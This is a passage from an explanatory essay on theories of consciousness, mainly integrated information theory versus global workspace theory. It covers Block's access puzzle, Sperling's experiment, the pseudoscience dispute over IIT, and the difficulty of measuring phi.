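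Even if the two theories explain different things, they still disagree about whether people can have experiences they can't access. IIT implies that they can, and supporters of GNWT generally doubt it.

It is hard to find out whether people can have experiences they can't access, a problem Block calls the methodological puzzle. The best evidence that someone had an experience is that they report it, but people can report only what they have accessed. Suppose researchers want to know whether activity in the visual cortex is enough for experience, or whether the person also needs access. Whenever the person reports seeing something, both the activity and the access are present. Without access, the person says they saw nothing, whether they had no experience or had one they couldn't access.

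Block's solution is to look for the best explanation of all the evidence, including evidence about the brain, instead of taking each report at face value. One of his main examples is an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly flashed three rows of four letters. People said they had seen all the letters, but they could name only about four. When a tone just after the letters vanished signaled which row to name, they could name about three of the four letters in any row. They didn't know in advance which row they would have to name, so they must have had information about roughly nine of the twelve letters when the tone sounded.

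According to Block, people experienced nearly all the letters in detail but could access only a few at a time, which explains both their performance and their impression of having seen everything. Dehaene would say that most of the letters were "preconscious", meaning that information about them was strong enough to enter the workspace but had not yet done so. On this account, the letters in a row became conscious only after the tone directed attention to that row. People's impression of having seen everything could come from access to less detailed information, such as the fact that there were letters all over the screen.

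The experiment can't decide between these accounts, because both predict the same answers. Brain recordings don't obviously help either. If activity in the visual cortex was similar for letters people named and letters they didn't, Block could take this as a sign that they experienced both, while Dehaene could conclude that such activity isn't enough for experience.

Dehaene responds by making access the target of research, because scientists can define, measure and manipulate it. He expects the idea of a separate phenomenal consciousness to lose its appeal as scientists come to understand access. This is a sensible research strategy, but the fact that access is convenient to study isn't evidence that consciousness consists only of access. If Block is right, a complete theory of access would leave out the experiences that people can't report, and researchers couldn't detect the omission from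 reports.

When a patient who doesn't respond to anything under ketamine later describes a long dream, the report doesn't show that people can have experiences without access. The patient can describe the dream only because it reached memory, and memory is one of the processes that the workspace is supposed to supply with information.

| After ketamine | If consciousness is access | If experience can occur without access |
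|---|---|---|
| The patient describes a dream | The patient was probably conscious, and the dream was accessible | The same, although the patient may also have experienced more than was accessible |
| The patient remembers nothing | The patient was unconscious, or forgot what had been accessible | Either of these, or the patient had experiences that never became accessible |

So a remembered dream challenges only GNWT's claims about which parts of the brain must take part, not its core. The theories could disagree most about a patient who remembers nothing, but that patient's reports can't help settle the disagreement. A high PCI would be some evidence of experience, but it can't show whether the patient had experiences of a kind that nobody in the index's validation group could have reported.

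### Is integrated information theory scientific?

These problems have led to an unusually bitter dispute. The open letter of September 2023 argued that IIT should be labelled pseudoscience until researchers could test the whole theory, not just components it shares with other theories. It also warned that public acceptance of IIT might influence medical decisions about coma patients and debates about abortion and animal research.

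The dispute continued in 2025 in *Nature Neuroscience*, where critics calling themselves "IIT-Concerned" argued that IIT's core claims were untestable even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied that the critics were judging the theory by the assumptions of a rival approach, which starts from what the brain does rather than from experience. In a third paper, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth called for the field to move beyond both sides' labels.

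The critics are right that Cogitate left IIT's core untested, but a theory isn't pseudoscience just because nobody can test all of it at once. IIT's supporters also publicly committed to predictions and accepted that one had not been confirmed, which pseudoscientists don't usually do.

Some critics object mainly to what IIT implies about simple physical systems. Barrett and colleagues accept that IIT implies space is tiled with things that are at least rudimentarily conscious, but they don't think this counts against the theory. Kleiner and Hoel explain why a strange implication doesn't refute a theory. To show that a grid of logic gates isn't conscious, a critic needs independent evidence about whether it experiences anything, and intuition is not very good evidence about that.

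Barrett and colleagues also distinguish between strong and weak IIT. Strong IIT is the claim that every experience, in any physical system, is identical to the structure that the theory's mathematics describes. Weak IIT is the more limited claim that measures of integration and information help to explain consciousness in particular circumstances, such as the difference between wakefulness and deep sleep in people. The PCI results support weak IIT, but someone can accept them without accepting any of strong IIT's claims about grids or feedforward twins.

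The unfolding argument is a serious problem for strong IIT and a minor one for weak IIT. Weak IIT makes no claim about systems very different from the ones researchers have studied, so an imaginary twin can't refute it. Weak IIT is also a less direct rival to GNWT, whose supporters can accept that consciousness fades when the cortex loses integration.

Strong IIT is also hard to test fully because researchers would have to measure phi. He and colleagues studied how much an experiment could reveal about phi in networks of four or five units. In one network of four, when one unit was not recorded, the data were compatible with any value from 0 to 1.13 bits, almost the whole range up to the four-unit maximum of 1.21. More recordings of the same kind would not have narrowed the range. In a network of five with two hidden units, directly setting the state of one hidden unit distinguished two versions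 of the network that were otherwise indistinguishable. Neuroscientists can record from only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a human brain, and can set the states of even fewer.

Phi can also change abruptly. In one four-unit network, an arbitrarily small decrease in one unit's reliability reduced phi from 1.13 to 0.33 bits, because a different cut now did the least damage. A researcher with almost perfect measurements could therefore get phi badly wrong. However, the same decrease changed the full causal structure, which IIT identifies with the experience itself, by only about 0.02%. A large jump in phi therefore need not mean a large change in what the system experiences.
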